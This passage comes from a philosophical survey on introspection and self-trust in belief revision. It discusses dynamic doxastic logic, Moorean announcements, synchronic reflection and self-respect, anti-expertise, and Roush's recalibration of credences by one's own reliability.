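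Lindström and Rabinowicz (1997), in *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic*, credit Isaac Levi (1988) and André Fuhrmann (1989) with discovering the problem. Fuhrmann's version, the "paradox of serious possibility", assumes both positive and negative introspection. Negative introspection guarantees that the agent has noticed its lack of opinion, so Fuhrmann does not have to assume this separately. An agent with both kinds of introspection would become inconsistent whenever it learned something on which it had no opinion.

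The objection that nobody is so introspective, which one might raise against Fuhrmann, is much weaker against the case of Lund, where steps 1 to 3 use no introspection principle. Those steps need only one belief about oneself, and most people who have no idea whether it is raining in Lund know that they have no idea.

### Giving up Preservation

Preservation is the obvious principle to question, because the traveller ought to drop her belief that she has no opinion about the rain even though the news did not contradict it. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1997) therefore consider applying Preservation only to beliefs about the outside world. This blocks step 1, but it leaves all her beliefs about herself unprotected, including those she has no reason to drop. For example, a weather report gives her no reason to stop believing that she believes the earth is round.

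Conditionals provide a separate reason to restrict Preservation. On a test that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a person accepts "if *A*, then *B*" exactly when she would believe *B* on learning *A*. Suppose the traveller believes that her train leaves at nine and accepts that if it does not, it leaves at ten. She then learns that a freight train has the ten o'clock slot. She can still believe that her train leaves at nine, but she should give up the conditional. Gärdenfors proved that conditionals of this kind cannot be combined with the AGM postulates. Lindström and Rabinowicz find this unsurprising, because accepting such a conditional reflects how one is disposed to change one's beliefs, and news can change that disposition without contradicting any of those beliefs.

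#### Cautious expansion

Lindström and Rabinowicz also try to specify which beliefs about herself the traveller should drop. They start from Levi's idea that an agent revises by *p* in two steps, first giving up ¬*p*, if it believes it, and then adding *p*. They insert a step before the addition, in which the agent gives up the belief that it does not believe *p*. They call this new step and the addition together "cautious expansion". In the Lund case, the traveller first stops believing that she does not believe it is raining, and then adds the belief that it is raining.

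Before the news, the traveller may also have believed that she believed that she had no such belief, and so on upwards. Giving up the lowest of these beliefs does not automatically remove the others, and any that remain will be false. Lindström and Rabinowicz deal with this by assuming that her beliefs about her own beliefs are always true. She then cannot believe that she holds a belief she has given up, so giving up the lowest one removes all the rest. They would like to assume the same of her beliefs about how she would respond to further news, since some of those may have depended on the belief she gave up.

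They do not assume that she has positive or negative introspection, because her procedure can violate both. After the first step, for example, she still does not believe that it is raining, but she no longer believes that she lacks this belief.

Lindström and Rabinowicz admit that relying so heavily on this assumption seems ad hoc, and they then show that it is also "a rather dangerous medicine". Suppose somebody correctly tells the traveller, "It is raining in Lund, and you do not believe it." By Success, she comes to believe both halves, so she believes that it is raining and also believes that she does not believe it. Since her beliefs about her own beliefs are always true, it follows that she does not believe it is raining, which is a contradiction. No possible state of mind meets these conditions, so she cannot revise her beliefs by this truth. A real person would easily conclude that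 it is raining and that she had not believed it until now.

### Learning that one is wrong

The first part of Lindström and Rabinowicz's third lemma is a more general result, and its proof does not use Preservation. The result concerns an agent that meets three conditions, whatever sentence it learns.

- It satisfies Success.
- It can always carry out the revision, so there is some state of mind for it to move to.
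- If the sentence is true, the agent is consistent afterwards.

Suppose that the agent also has veridical introspection, BB*p* → B*p*, both before and after every revision. Then all its beliefs are true.

To prove this, suppose that it has a false belief *p*. The sentence "the agent believes *p*, and *p* is false" is then true.

1. The agent can therefore revise by this sentence and be consistent afterwards.
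2. By Success and closure, it then believes that it believes *p*, and it believes ¬*p*.
3. By veridical introspection, it believes *p*.
4. So it believes both *p* and ¬*p*, which contradicts step 1.

Since self-trust implies veridical introspection, the lemma applies to any agent whose self-trust survives every revision. Self-trust makes an agent infallible when combined with the ability to accept any truth, but not by itself, as the traveller shows. Combining Stalnaker's principle with negative introspection for knowledge similarly collapses belief into knowledge, but the argument here makes no assumptions about knowledge.

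Suppose a woman believes her meeting is at three, and a colleague correctly tells her, "You believe the meeting is at three, and it is not." The sensible response is to stop believing that the meeting is at three. Once she does, what he said is no longer true.

But under the theory, success requires her to believe the colleague's sentence as a description of what she believes *after* hearing it, so she has to believe that she is mistaken now. If she still trusts herself, she reasons from "I believe that the meeting is at three" to "the meeting is at three", which contradicts the other half of what he told her.

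A different problem arises if the colleague makes a simpler remark, "You believe that the meeting has moved to Friday", when she has never considered the possibility. Success then requires her to believe that she believes this, and veridical introspection implies that she does believe it. The remark would become true because the colleague made it, although it gave her no evidence about the meeting. The same would happen with any other sentence, so anyone could give her a belief just by telling her that she already had it.

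In the earlier case, when the traveller realised that she must have believed the café was open, she could either conclude that it was open or stop trusting herself about whether it was. An agent whose self-trust survives every revision does not have the second option.

The other part of the lemma concerns agents that are never wrong about what they do *not* believe. If such an agent could consistently revise by any truth, it would believe every truth. The proof is parallel, but uses "*p*, and you do not believe it" instead of the colleague's sentence. A consistent agent with positive introspection meets the condition, so any KD45 agent that could revise in this way would have to be omniscient as well as infallible. Self-trust alone does not lead to omniscience, since it allows an agent to believe something while believing that it does not believe it.

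### Separating the state before from the state after

Lindström and Rabinowicz think any reasonable theory of revision should satisfy the three conditions in the lemma, so they keep the conditions and change how to interpret them. When the traveller hears about the rain, she moves from one state of mind to another, and afterwards she can have beliefs about both states. Their "two-dimensional" semantics represents separately the state in which an agent holds a belief and the state the belief is about.

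On this reading, Preservation and Success still imply [∗*r*]B¬B*r*, but the formula now means that after the news, the traveller believes that she did not believe *r* before it. That belief is true and not paradoxical. Lindström and Rabinowicz add an operator, †, for beliefs about the new state. The Moorean belief would be [∗*r*]†B¬B*r*, which does not follow.

The introspection principles then apply only when the two states are the same. After the news, the traveller believes that it was raining in Lund while she still had no opinion about it. It doesn't follow that she believes she believed it then, so positive introspection no longer produces a contradiction. The proof about false beliefs fails at step 3 for the same reason. The woman now believes that a moment ago she believed the meeting was at three, but veridical introspection does not require her to believe now that it was at three.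 She can trust all her present beliefs and still accept that one of her earlier ones was false. Likewise, if she accepts that she used to believe the meeting had moved to Friday, she can think that belief was mistaken.

The main drawback is that the postulates now determine only what the agent believes about the old state, and the traveller also needs beliefs about the new one. Lindström and Rabinowicz propose that beliefs about the outside world carry over automatically. If she thinks it was raining in Lund when she heard the news, she also thinks it is raining now, since hearing the news did not affect the weather. They do not find a general rule for which beliefs about her own beliefs carry over. Her belief that she believes the earth is round should carry over, but her belief that she has no opinion about the rain should not.

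#### Putting dates on beliefs

Giacomo Bonanno's logic achieves much the same by giving each belief a time. Enqvist and Olsson (2013), in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*, compare it with the other proposals. Write B₀ for belief before the news, B₁ for belief after it, and I₁*r* for "*r* is the information that arrives at time 1". From the traveller's awareness that she has no opinion, Preservation gives

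I₁*r* → B₁¬B₀*r*.

She believes afterwards that she had no belief beforehand. The paradox would need B₁¬B₁*r*, and Preservation does not supply it.

The dates also show how the woman can still trust her beliefs after the colleague's remark. Let *m* be "the meeting is at three". She learns that she believed *m* at time 0 (B₀*m*) and that *m* is false (¬*m*). At time 1 she trusts her beliefs at time 1, so she believes B₁*m* → *m*. This is compatible with what she has learned, and she can conclude that she no longer believes *m*.

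But dating beliefs does not always keep Success consistent with self-trust. The colleague might have said, "Even after hearing this, you will believe that the meeting is at three, and it is not." By Success, she would then believe B₁*m* and ¬*m* at time 1, which contradicts her trust in her beliefs at that time. Like the island native's "You will never believe that I am a knight", the sentence is about what the hearer believes after hearing it.

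Lindström and Rabinowicz treat coming to believe something about one's *new* state as a separate, "forward-looking" kind of revision. Their example is a computer instructed to reorganise its beliefs to include a given sentence. They expect this kind of revision to satisfy Success but not Preservation. It also cannot always leave the agent consistent, because some sentences, such as "it is raining, but I do not believe it", are "doxastic blindspots", which can be true but which the agent cannot consistently believe of its own present state.

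#### Learning more than the news

Segerberg keeps a single belief operator and changes what the agent revises by. On Enqvist and Olsson's account, he proposes that to learn *r* is to revise by "*r*, and I believe *r*" rather than by *r* alone. This solves the case of Lund. Before the news, the traveller believes that she does not believe *r*, so the longer sentence contradicts her beliefs and Preservation does not apply. Afterwards she believes that it is raining and that she believes it. Segerberg shows that closure, consistency and positive introspection rule out a similar problem one level up, with beliefs about whether she believes that she believes *r*.

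Enqvist and Olsson object that he gives no independent reason for the new definition. People often learn about the weather without thinking about their own minds, and it is not clear why learning that it is raining should always include learning that one believes it. They argue that the proposal works, at best, for agents that reflect on each belief as they acquire it.

The example of the woman with the meeting raises a more serious difficulty. In the logics that Segerberg recommends, anyone who revises their beliefs by "*p* is false, and I believe *p*" provably becomes inconsistent. He accepts this and classes such sentences as blindspots. But the colleague's remark is a useful correction, and a theory on which it makes the hearer's beliefs inconsistent does not explain how people learn from it.

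### Static and dynamic revision

Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014), in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision*, think that Success is the real source of the problem. They distinguish two senses of "the result of a revision". *Static* revision concerns what the agent would believe, on learning *p*, about how things were before it learned *p*. *Dynamic* revision concerns what the agent believes after learning *p* about how things are now, including its own changed beliefs. Success always holds for static revision. They argue that for dynamic revision it holds for sentences about the outside world but fails for some sentences about the agent's beliefs.

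Baltag and colleagues accuse Lindström and Rabinowicz, and Segerberg in one of his papers, of a conceptual mistake in assuming that Success always holds. They say the mistake led Segerberg to a logical error, because he included Success as an axiom of a system whose own models contain counterexamples to it. They agree with the thinking behind the two-dimensional semantics, but complain that it keeps Success only by changing the meaning of [∗*p*]. In their view, [∗*p*] should describe the move from the old state to the new one, and Success should be given up where it fails.

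The simplest model of dynamic revision is a public announcement. When somebody truthfully announces *p*, the agent deletes every world where *p* is false and removes it from every row of the table. If the traveller hears that the café is open, *w*₃ disappears from the row for *w*₂ too. In *w*₂ she then believes that the café is open, so she comes to believe that she believes it. This resolves the question that the two-dimensional semantics left open, because the new rows determine all her beliefs about her new beliefs. She keeps her belief that she believes the earth is round, since she still believes it is round in *w*₂.

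Deleting worlds is not enough when the news contradicts what the agent believes. Van Benthem and Smets point out that the agent may then have no worlds left that are compatible with its beliefs, and so believe everything. They therefore use models that rank worlds by plausibility, in which an agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds. The example of the woman with the meeting needs only two worlds, *x* and *y*. Before the announcement, she considers *x* more plausible than *y* in both worlds, so she believes that the meeting is at three.

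| World | Meeting at three? | "You believe it is at three, and it is not" | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (more plausible) | yes | false | deleted |
| *y* (less plausible, actual) | no | true | the only world left |

Once *x* is eliminated, *y* is the most plausible world left, so she stops believing that the meeting is at three and believes that it is not. She has self-trust both before the announcement, when her beliefs are true in her most plausible world, *x*, and afterwards, when her new beliefs are true in *y*. She has accepted the colleague's correction of her false belief and stayed consistent. The lemma does not apply because Success fails. She does not believe the colleague's sentence after the announcement, and she is right not to, because it is now false.

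The model has no corresponding result for the remark "You believe that the meeting has moved to Friday" when it is made to a woman who does not believe this. Public announcements have to be true, and the remark is false. If she knows what she believes, the remark is false in every world she has not ruled out, so deleting the worlds where it is false leaves none. In practice she would presumably reject the remark, but AGM's Success postulate requires her to accept it.

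#### Which postulate is to blame

Each side in this dispute is right about one case. The traveller should come to believe that it is raining in Lund, so Success is harmless there, but Preservation makes her keep an outdated belief about herself. Preservation does not apply to the woman with the meeting, because her colleague contradicts what she believes. In her case, Success alone requires her to believe a sentence that has stopped being true. A dynamic theory therefore has to restrict both postulates. Enqvist and Olsson confirm this for Preservation in a system of Johan van Benthem's, where the postulate holds for simple facts about the world but not for the belief that one does not believe *r*.

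They also argue that this system, the two-dimensional semantics and Bonanno's logic all offer the same solution. Each separates the agent's beliefs about the old state from its beliefs about the new one. In the table, Bʳ stands for static revision by *r*.

| After learning *r*, the traveller believes that | Two-dimensional | Time-indexed | Static and dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| she did not believe *r* before | [∗*r*]B¬B*r* | I₁*r* → B₁¬B₀*r* | Bʳ¬B*r* |
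| she does not believe *r* now | [∗*r*]†B¬B*r* | I₁*r* → B₁¬B₁*r* | [∗*r*]B¬B*r* |

In all three systems, the formulas in the first row follow from her knowing that she had no opinion, and those in the second row do not.

Enqvist and Olsson support their claim by translating van Benthem's system into the two-dimensional one, and the two-dimensional one into Bonanno's. They compare the agreement to the discovery that Turing machines and recursive functions define the same class of computable functions, which many people take as evidence that both definitions are right. The comparison is generous, because Enqvist and Olsson translate in only one direction and prove only that valid inferences remain valid, not that invalid ones remain invalid. The three systems share an idea but are not equivalent. They also differ in a way that matters for self-trust, because Bonanno's language can still express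 a sentence about what the agent believes when the sentence arrives, and Success then causes the same problem as before.

### Which announcements undermine themselves

*Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, by Holliday and Icard, answers a question about announcements that delete worlds which is closely related to how many exceptions Success has, if any. The paper calls a sentence successful if it always stays true when the agent learns it. That is, whenever the sentence is true and is also true in some world compatible with the agent's beliefs, it is still true after the agent deletes the worlds where it was false.

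An introspective agent believes any successful sentence after it is announced, because the sentence stays true in every world the agent still considers possible. A sentence that the agent doesn't believe after its announcement is therefore unsuccessful.

Hintikka noticed in 1962 that telling someone "*p* is true but you do not know it" makes the sentence false. Holliday and Icard prove that, for a single agent whose beliefs obey KD45, every "unsuccessful" sentence (one that can become false by being announced) is of this "Moorean" kind, though sometimes heavily disguised.

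To define "Moorean," they first rewrite a sentence as a list of alternatives. Each alternative combines some facts about the world, some things the agent believes, and some things the agent's beliefs leave open. A sentence is Moorean if, in at least one alternative, learning the facts could rule out something the alternative describes as open. The simplest example is "It is raining, and you do not believe it." This means that it is raining and that the agent's beliefs leave open that it is not. Learning that it is raining rules out that possibility.

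A less obvious example is "The café is open, and for all you believe, the owner may be ill." This is usually harmless, but suppose the traveller believes that the café closes whenever its owner is ill. When she learns that it is open, she concludes that the owner is well, and the second half of the sentence becomes false. If the speaker had added that, for all the traveller believed, the café might be open *and* the owner ill, the sentence would have ruled out that belief and would no longer be Moorean.

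For an introspective agent, then, the exceptions to Success among these announcements form a single family. The theorem does not cover the colleague's remark about the meeting, because the definition of success applies only to sentences that the agent has not already ruled out, and an agent with self-trust has ruled out that it has a false belief. Analyzing that remark requires the plausibility ranking.

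The theorem also depends on introspection. Suppose a man would know if his airline had cancelled his flight. It hasn't, and he has no opinion about whether it has, but he hasn't noticed that he has no opinion.

| World | Flight cancelled? | Worlds compatible with his information there |
|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ (actual) | no | *u*₁, *u*₂ |
| *u*₂ | yes | *u*₂ |

Somebody tells him, "You have no opinion about whether your flight is cancelled." This is true in *u*₁ and false in *u*₂, so he deletes *u*₂ and concludes that the flight is going ahead. He now has an opinion, so the announcement has become false, even though it stated no fact about the flight and is not Moorean. Holliday and Icard show that non-Moorean exceptions also appear when several agents have beliefs about one another. Excluding Moorean sentences is therefore enough to protect Success only for a single agent that knows what it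 does and does not believe.

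## Trusting one's own degrees of belief

A credence is neither true nor false, so an agent cannot trust its credences by believing that they are true. It can, however, think them too high or too low. Suppose the traveller's credence that her train leaves at nine is 0.7. She distrusts this credence if, on the supposition that she has it, she thinks the probability of a nine o'clock departure is something other than 0.7. An agent that never distrusts itself in this way treats its own credences as it would treat those of a complete expert:

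*p*(*A* | *p*(*A*) = *n*) = *n*,

for every proposition *A* and every number *n*. This is synchronic reflection, or SR, initials that also fit Christensen's name for it, Self-Respect.

SR requires more than the triviality that anyone whose credence is 0.7 has a credence of 0.7, because its left-hand side is a credence in *A* on the supposition that one's credence in *A* has a particular value. A gambler who knows that he gets carried away can suppose that his credence in his horse's winning is 0.7 and, on that supposition, give the horse only an even chance, which violates SR.

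Van Fraassen called SR the "uncontroversial" part of his Reflection principle, Robert Koons thought a version of it "virtually undeniable", and John Vickers described it as a well-known principle of epistemic logic. Christensen explains its appeal. An agent that satisfies SR merely refrains from disapproving of its own present credences, without ranking itself above anybody else. Such disapproval seems close to a Moorean belief. It also looks like a failure to use evidence, because if the gambler thinks that excitement has pushed his credence too high, he ought to have lowered it already. An agent that violates SR can also lose money on a series of bets that it considers individually fair.

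### Perfect self-knowledge

SR follows from coherence if the agent also knows its own credences perfectly. Christensen develops this argument from a 1987 paper by Jordan Howard Sobel and splits perfect self-knowledge into two conditions.

- Confidence: for every number *n*, the agent is either certain that its credence in *A* is *n* or certain that it is not.
- Accuracy: these certainties are correct.

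Let *N* be "the train leaves at nine", and suppose that the traveller meets both conditions and has a credence of 0.7 in *N*.

1. By Confidence, she is either certain that her credence in *N* is 0.7 or certain that it is not. By Accuracy, she cannot be certain that it is not. So she is certain that it is 0.7.
2. Supposing something she is already certain of changes none of her credences, so *p*(*N* | *p*(*N*) = 0.7) = *p*(*N*).
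3. Since *p*(*N*) is 0.7, the conditional credence is also 0.7, as SR requires.

She is certain that her credence in *N* is not any other number, such as 0.4. Calculating her credence in *N* on the supposition that this credence is 0.4 would then involve dividing by zero, so SR does not apply.

This derivation establishes SR as easily as negative introspection established self-trust for outright belief. It uses no information about trains, and the traveller would still satisfy SR if she had picked 0.7 by rolling dice. In *Second Guessing*, Roush considers it a mere artefact of the probabilistic framework that knowing what one's credences are implies that they are what they ought to be.

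Christensen objects to Confidence. He mentions Timothy Williamson's argument that nobody can tell a credence of 0.2 from one of 0.2000000001, so nobody should be certain that their credence is exactly 0.2. He hesitates to apply this to an ideal agent, whose access to its own mind might be perfect. But even an agent with perfect access would need evidence that its access was perfect, and he thinks no evidence could justify being *certain* of it. Agents can clearly be wrong about their credences, so an agent that dismissed the possibility entirely would be overconfident and therefore less than ideally rational.

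Roush rejects both conditions. She argues that whether someone has a certain credence is an empirical matter, and that rationality does not require perfect knowledge of it, just as it does not require perfect knowledge of how many people have swine flu. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush 2016) gives the example of employers with implicit bias. They would sincerely deny that women or minorities are less qualified, but experiments have shown people favouring some CVs over others that differ only in the racial association of the name. Following Frank Ramsey, Roush identifies a degree of belief with a disposition to act, so on her view these employers have credences they do not know about. Someone who thinks of a degree of belief as a feeling would find this harder to accept, since it is odd to have a feeling without feeling it.

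### Three bets

Bettors whose credences are incoherent can lose money whatever happens. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would think 70p a fair price for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p a fair price for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. She would pay £1.20 for both tickets, which together are certain to pay exactly £1.

Christensen constructs a similar loss for a bettor who violates SR. On the supposition that her credence in *A* is 0.5, she gives *A* a credence of only 0.1. Let *n* now be her credence, which may be tiny, that her credence in *A* is 0.5. A bookie who knows all her credences offers her three bets.

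- Bet 1: she wins £(1 − *n*) if her credence in *A* is 0.5, and loses £*n* otherwise.
- Bet 2: if her credence in *A* is 0.5, she loses £9 if *A* is true and wins £1 if it is false. Otherwise the bet is off.
- Bet 3: she wins £5 if *A* is true and loses £5 if it is false. The bookie offers this bet only if her credence in *A* is 0.5.

She thinks each bet is fair when he offers it. Bet 1 has an expected value of *n*(1 − *n*) − (1 − *n*)*n*, which is zero. Given that bet 2 is on, her credence is 0.1 that she will lose £9 and 0.9 that she will gain £1, so the expected loss and gain cancel out. Bet 3 is fair to anyone with a credence of 0.5 in *A*.

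| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence is 0.5, *A* is true | +£(1 − *n*) | −£9 | +£5 | −£(3 + *n*) |
| Her credence is 0.5, *A* is false | +£(1 − *n*) | +£1 | −£5 | −£(3 + *n*) |
| Her credence is not 0.5 | −£*n* | off | not offered | −£*n* |

She therefore loses £(3 + *n*) if her credence in *A* is 0.5, and £*n* if it is not. The bets are all made at one time, unlike those in the corresponding argument for van Fraassen's Reflection, so nobody can object that she just changed her mind between them.

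Christensen nevertheless denies that the loss shows any irrationality. If her credence is not 0.5, the bookie sells her only bets 1 and 2, which would win her £(2 − *n*) if her credence were 0.5 and *A* were false. If her credence is 0.5, he sells her all three bets, which would win her £(5 − *n*) if her credence were something else and *A* were true. So neither package loses in every possible situation. The bookie can pick the package that is sure to make him a profit only because he knows what her credence is and she does not. The two rain tickets, by contrast, cost her 20p whatever the weather, and the bookie needs no information that she lacks to sell them. A bookie who has secretly counted the coins in her purse could also make a certain profit from bets about how many there are, and nobody would think her irrational for losing.

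The comparison with the purse works only if ignorance of one's own credences is an ordinary gap in one's knowledge. Someone who thinks a rational agent must know its own mind will say the bookie is exploiting a defect in the bettor. But that person already requires perfect self-knowledge, and SR follows from that requirement without any argument about bets.

### The Messiah

The psychologists who find a slight Messiah complex in most people of a certain culture also supply Christensen's counterexample to SR. They tell him that he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He doubts it, but he should take them seriously. If he supposes that they are right, should he conclude that there is one chance in ten thousand that he is the Messiah? Clearly not, since millions of other people have the same credence. If a hundred million people had it and it were appropriate for all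 of them, one would expect ten thousand Messiahs. So he puts his chances at less than one in a million, even on the supposition that his credence is one in ten thousand:

*p*(*M* | *p*(*M*) = 0.0001) < 0.000001.

This violates SR, and seems to be just what his evidence requires.

It is also perfectly coherent. Suppose that his actual credence in being the Messiah is one in ten million. He is 95 per cent confident that this is his credence, and gives the other 5 per cent to the psychologists' figure. On either supposition, he thinks his chance of being the Messiah is one in ten million, so his overall credence should be one in ten million, and it is. If he satisfied SR for both figures, coherence would require an overall credence of

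0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001,

or about five in a million. He would have to be fifty times more confident of being the Messiah merely because he might have a slight Messiah complex.

A defender of SR could reply that it describes an ideal, and that Christensen admits he is not ideally rational. But if Christensen is right about Confidence, an ideally rational agent would also leave open that it has credences it does not know about. Such an agent could get the same evidence from the same psychologists and would have to respond in the same way.

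### The sunny walk

Some violations of SR seem irrational. Christensen imagines that he is planning to walk around London tomorrow and suspects that he is too optimistic about the weather. Let *S* be "tomorrow will be sunny".

- On the supposition that his credence in *S* is 0.8, he gives *S* a credence of only 0.6.
- He is 90 per cent confident that his credence in *S* is 0.8.
- His credence in *S* is in fact 0.8.

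Given the first two facts, coherence requires his credence in *S* to be between 0.54 and 0.64. The 90 per cent contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the remaining 10 per cent contributes from 0 (if he is sure that it will not be sunny in that case) to 0.1 (if he is sure that it will). His credence is 0.8, so by his own standards he has not used evidence that sun is only about 60 per cent likely.

He could become coherent either by lowering his credence in *S* to about 0.6 and recognising that he has done so, or by deciding that he is not an optimist after all. Coherence gives no reason to prefer one change to the other.

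The walker is irrational because he is confident that he has the credence he distrusts, a confidence the man with the psychologists lacks. A Moorean belief is a conjunction, "it will be sunny, but I don't believe it", whereas a violation of SR is more like a conditional, "if I have this credence, it is wrong". Someone who doubts the antecedent can reasonably accept the conditional. Christensen therefore proposes a moderate principle. To the extent that an agent is confident of having a credence of *c* in *A*, and its actual credence is close to *c*, it must come close to satisfying SR for *c*.

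Some algebra makes this exact. Let *x* be the agent's credence in *A* on the supposition that its credence is *c*, and let *y* be its credence in *A* on the supposition that its credence is something else. If it gives a credence of ε to not having *c*, coherence requires

*p*(*A*) = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*y*.

Since *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, *p*(*A*) differs from *x* by at most ε. So if the agent's actual credence is within δ of *c*, *x* must be within ε + δ of *c*. For the walker, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, so his conditional credence must be within 0.1 of 0.8, and 0.6 is too low. For the man who assigns the psychologists' figure a probability of only 5 per cent, ε is 0.95 and the formula hardly constrains him. If ε and δ are both zero, SR holds exactly, as Sobel's argument showed.

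Christensen acknowledges that nobody is 90 per cent confident that his credence in sun is exactly 0.8, but the argument still works with ranges instead of exact credences. If the walker's credence in sun is between 0.7 and 0.9, and he is confident that it is, then his credence in sun on the supposition that his credence is in that range cannot be far outside the range.

### Respect for oneself and respect for evidence

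Christensen does not regard his moderate principle as a special duty to oneself. It follows from coherence, so violating it is no worse than any other incoherence. It also applies to agents who do not think of themselves as "I". A man might be confident that "DC" has a credence of 0.8 in sunshine, and think DC is too optimistic. If he is DC and has that credence, he violates the principle, even if he has forgotten his own initials.

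The principle also extends to other people. Suppose that Christensen is 90 per cent confident that his wife has a credence of 0.8 in sun, which she does, and that he thinks sun only 60 per cent likely given that she has this credence. Coherence again requires his own credence in sun to be between 0.54 and 0.64. He therefore cannot coherently share her credence while distrusting it in this way, even if he does not realise that they agree.

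In both cases, a fact about somebody's credence is evidence about the weather, and he has to take account of it as he would a fact about the clouds. Christensen concludes that "epistemic self-respect is just respect for the evidence." People owe their own credences more of this respect than other people's because they usually know their own better, and because their own credences are automatically close to themselves.

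The second reason matters more than the comparison with his wife suggests. If Christensen settles on a credence of 0.6, he can keep thinking that his wife's credence of 0.8 is too high. But if he lowers his own credence from 0.8 to 0.6, he no longer has a credence of 0.8 to distrust. If he is coherent and knows what his credences are, he can disagree with his past self but not with his present one. This asymmetry is compatible with Christensen's view that self-respect comes from coherence alone, but it helps explain why SR seemed so much more secure than deference to anyone else.

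*Self-Respect Regained* (2011) defends SR against Christensen. It argues that he has refuted neither the argument from self-knowledge nor the one from betting, and that considerations about Moore's paradox make SR, or at least a slightly weaker version of it, a plausible norm. The weaker version seems wiser to defend, because the analogy with Moore's paradox is persuasive for the walker, who is confident that he has the credence he disapproves of, but the man who doubts the psychologists' figure has nothing like a Moorean belief. If the norm has to make an exception for him, it may require little that Christensen does not already accept, and the remaining dispute would be about whether the norm needs any support beyond coherence.

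### Anti-experts

The walker thinks only that he is somewhat optimistic. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) consider how much worse an opinion of themselves people can reasonably have. They distinguish an unreliable faculty, which does not track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to give wrong answers. A compass whose needle swings at random is unreliable and useless, but a hiker can navigate by an anti-reliable compass that always points south, as long as he knows that it does.

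Roy Sorensen defined an anti-expert about a claim as someone who either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. If *c* is "the station café is open", the traveller is an anti-expert about *c* exactly when

*c* ↔ ¬B*c*.

This has the same form as the sentence that the island native's statement made his visitor accept, "I am a knight exactly if you will never believe that I am", but here it could come from ordinary evidence. Suppose the traveller finds that the café has been open exactly when she did not believe it was. If she is consistent, has closure and knows what she does and does not believe, she cannot believe that she is an anti-expert about it today, for the same reason that her table could not represent a sentence that is true exactly when she does not believe it. If she believed that the café was open, she would infer that it was closed, and if she did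 not believe this, she would infer that it was open.

This holds no matter how bad her record is. Her friend doesn't have this problem, and can expect the café to be open whenever the traveller doesn't believe it is.

Egan and Elga illustrate the difference with Professor X, a geologist who learns from Professor Z's track record that Z's views on geology are highly inaccurate. Then she discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga think she should change her views about geology so that she is no longer an anti-expert, because her past errors are evidence that her present views are mistaken. She can then believe that she *was* an anti-expert.

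#### How many errors one can expect

Coherent degrees of belief allow some self-doubt but limit it. Suppose the traveller has a credence of 0.9 in each of ten claims and knows that she does. Her credences that each is false add up to 1, so she expects one error on average. Her credence that six or more are false therefore cannot exceed 1/6, because a higher credence would make her expect more than one error. This holds whether or not the claims are independent. The author in the preface paradox can be nearly certain that her book contains at least one mistake, but if she is confident of each claim and knows it, she cannot think that most of them are mistaken.

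Egan and Elga prove bounds of this sort using the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsity as 0. For a single claim, the idea is easy to see. If the traveller knows that her credence is *x*, she expects a penalty of

*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*),

which is never more than 0.25. She could guarantee a penalty of exactly 0.25 by giving the claim a credence of 0.5. So she expects her opinions to be at least as accurate as having no opinion either way. According to Christensen, Egan and Elga's proof assumes Confidence, which he rejects, but he accepts their essential insight. Coherence, confident and accurate beliefs about one's own credences, and a very low opinion of those credences do not fit together.

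Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objects that considering oneself an anti-expert sometimes makes a real person more rational. This need not conflict with the proofs, because real people often have poor access to their own beliefs. Others have thought that evidence of one's own incompetence might be so overwhelming that one should accept it even if doing so makes one incoherent.

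#### A reason to revise

Roush's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt contains a more damaging objection. Egan and Elga discuss a man whose memory for students' names is getting worse. His credence that a certain student was called Sarah used to be 0.99, and the news about his memory should reduce it to, say, 0.90. They show that later evidence against "Sarah" then lowers his credence more than it would have before. Suppose he hears somebody call her Kate, which is twenty times more likely if her name is not Sarah. A credence of 0.99 would fall only to 0.83, but a credence of 0.90 would fall to 0.31.

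Roush replies that the calculation explains what he should do after taking the news about his memory into account, but not how he takes it into account. If his credence in "Sarah" is 0.99 and he knows it, he gives "Sarah" only a 1 per cent chance of being false, so he cannot coherently think there is a 5 per cent chance that he is this confident and wrong. He therefore seems to face a trilemma: he can think himself unreliable, which gives him a reason to revise but makes him incoherent; he can stay coherent by not thinking himself unreliable, and revise for no reason; or he can ignore the news.

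### Correcting credences by one's reliability

Roush's own theory is meant to avoid the trilemma. She begins with a distinction between two readings of SR. On the restricted reading, it applies only when the agent has no other relevant information about probabilities, including information about how reliable its credences are. It then means that having a credence of *n* is not by itself a reason to have a different one, which is hard to deny. On the unrestricted reading, the agent should stick to *n* whatever else it learns:

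*p*(*A* | *p*(*A*) = *n* and *r*) = *n*, for any statement of probability *r*.

Roush thinks that SR seemed obvious because people had the restricted reading in mind, and that the counterexamples refute only the unrestricted one. The case of the Messiah fits this explanation, since the man distrusts a credence of 0.0001 because he knows how often people with such credences are right.

Her main example is a witness who saw a murder at close range and has a credence of 0.95 that John did it. The witness then reads research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Suppose the research indicates that witnesses in her situation with a credence of 0.95 are right 70 per cent of the time. If *J* is "John is the murderer" and Pr is objective probability, then

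Pr(*J* | *p*(*J*) = 0.95) = 0.7.

Roush calculates what her credence should now be in three steps.

1. The witness believes that her credence in *J* is 0.95, and that when it is 0.95 the objective probability of *J* is 0.7.
2. Together these imply that the objective probability of *J* is 0.7.
3. By David Lewis's Principal Principle, her credence in *J*, on the supposition that its objective probability is 0.7, should be 0.7.

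In general, if *z* is the objective probability of *A* given that the agent's credence in it is *n*,

*p*(*A* | *p*(*A*) = *n* and Pr(*A* | *p*(*A*) = *n*) = *z*) = *z*.

Roush calls this Cal, and the corresponding rule for changing one's credence Re-Cal. An agent that learns its credence, and how reliable it is at that credence, should adopt *z* by conditionalization.

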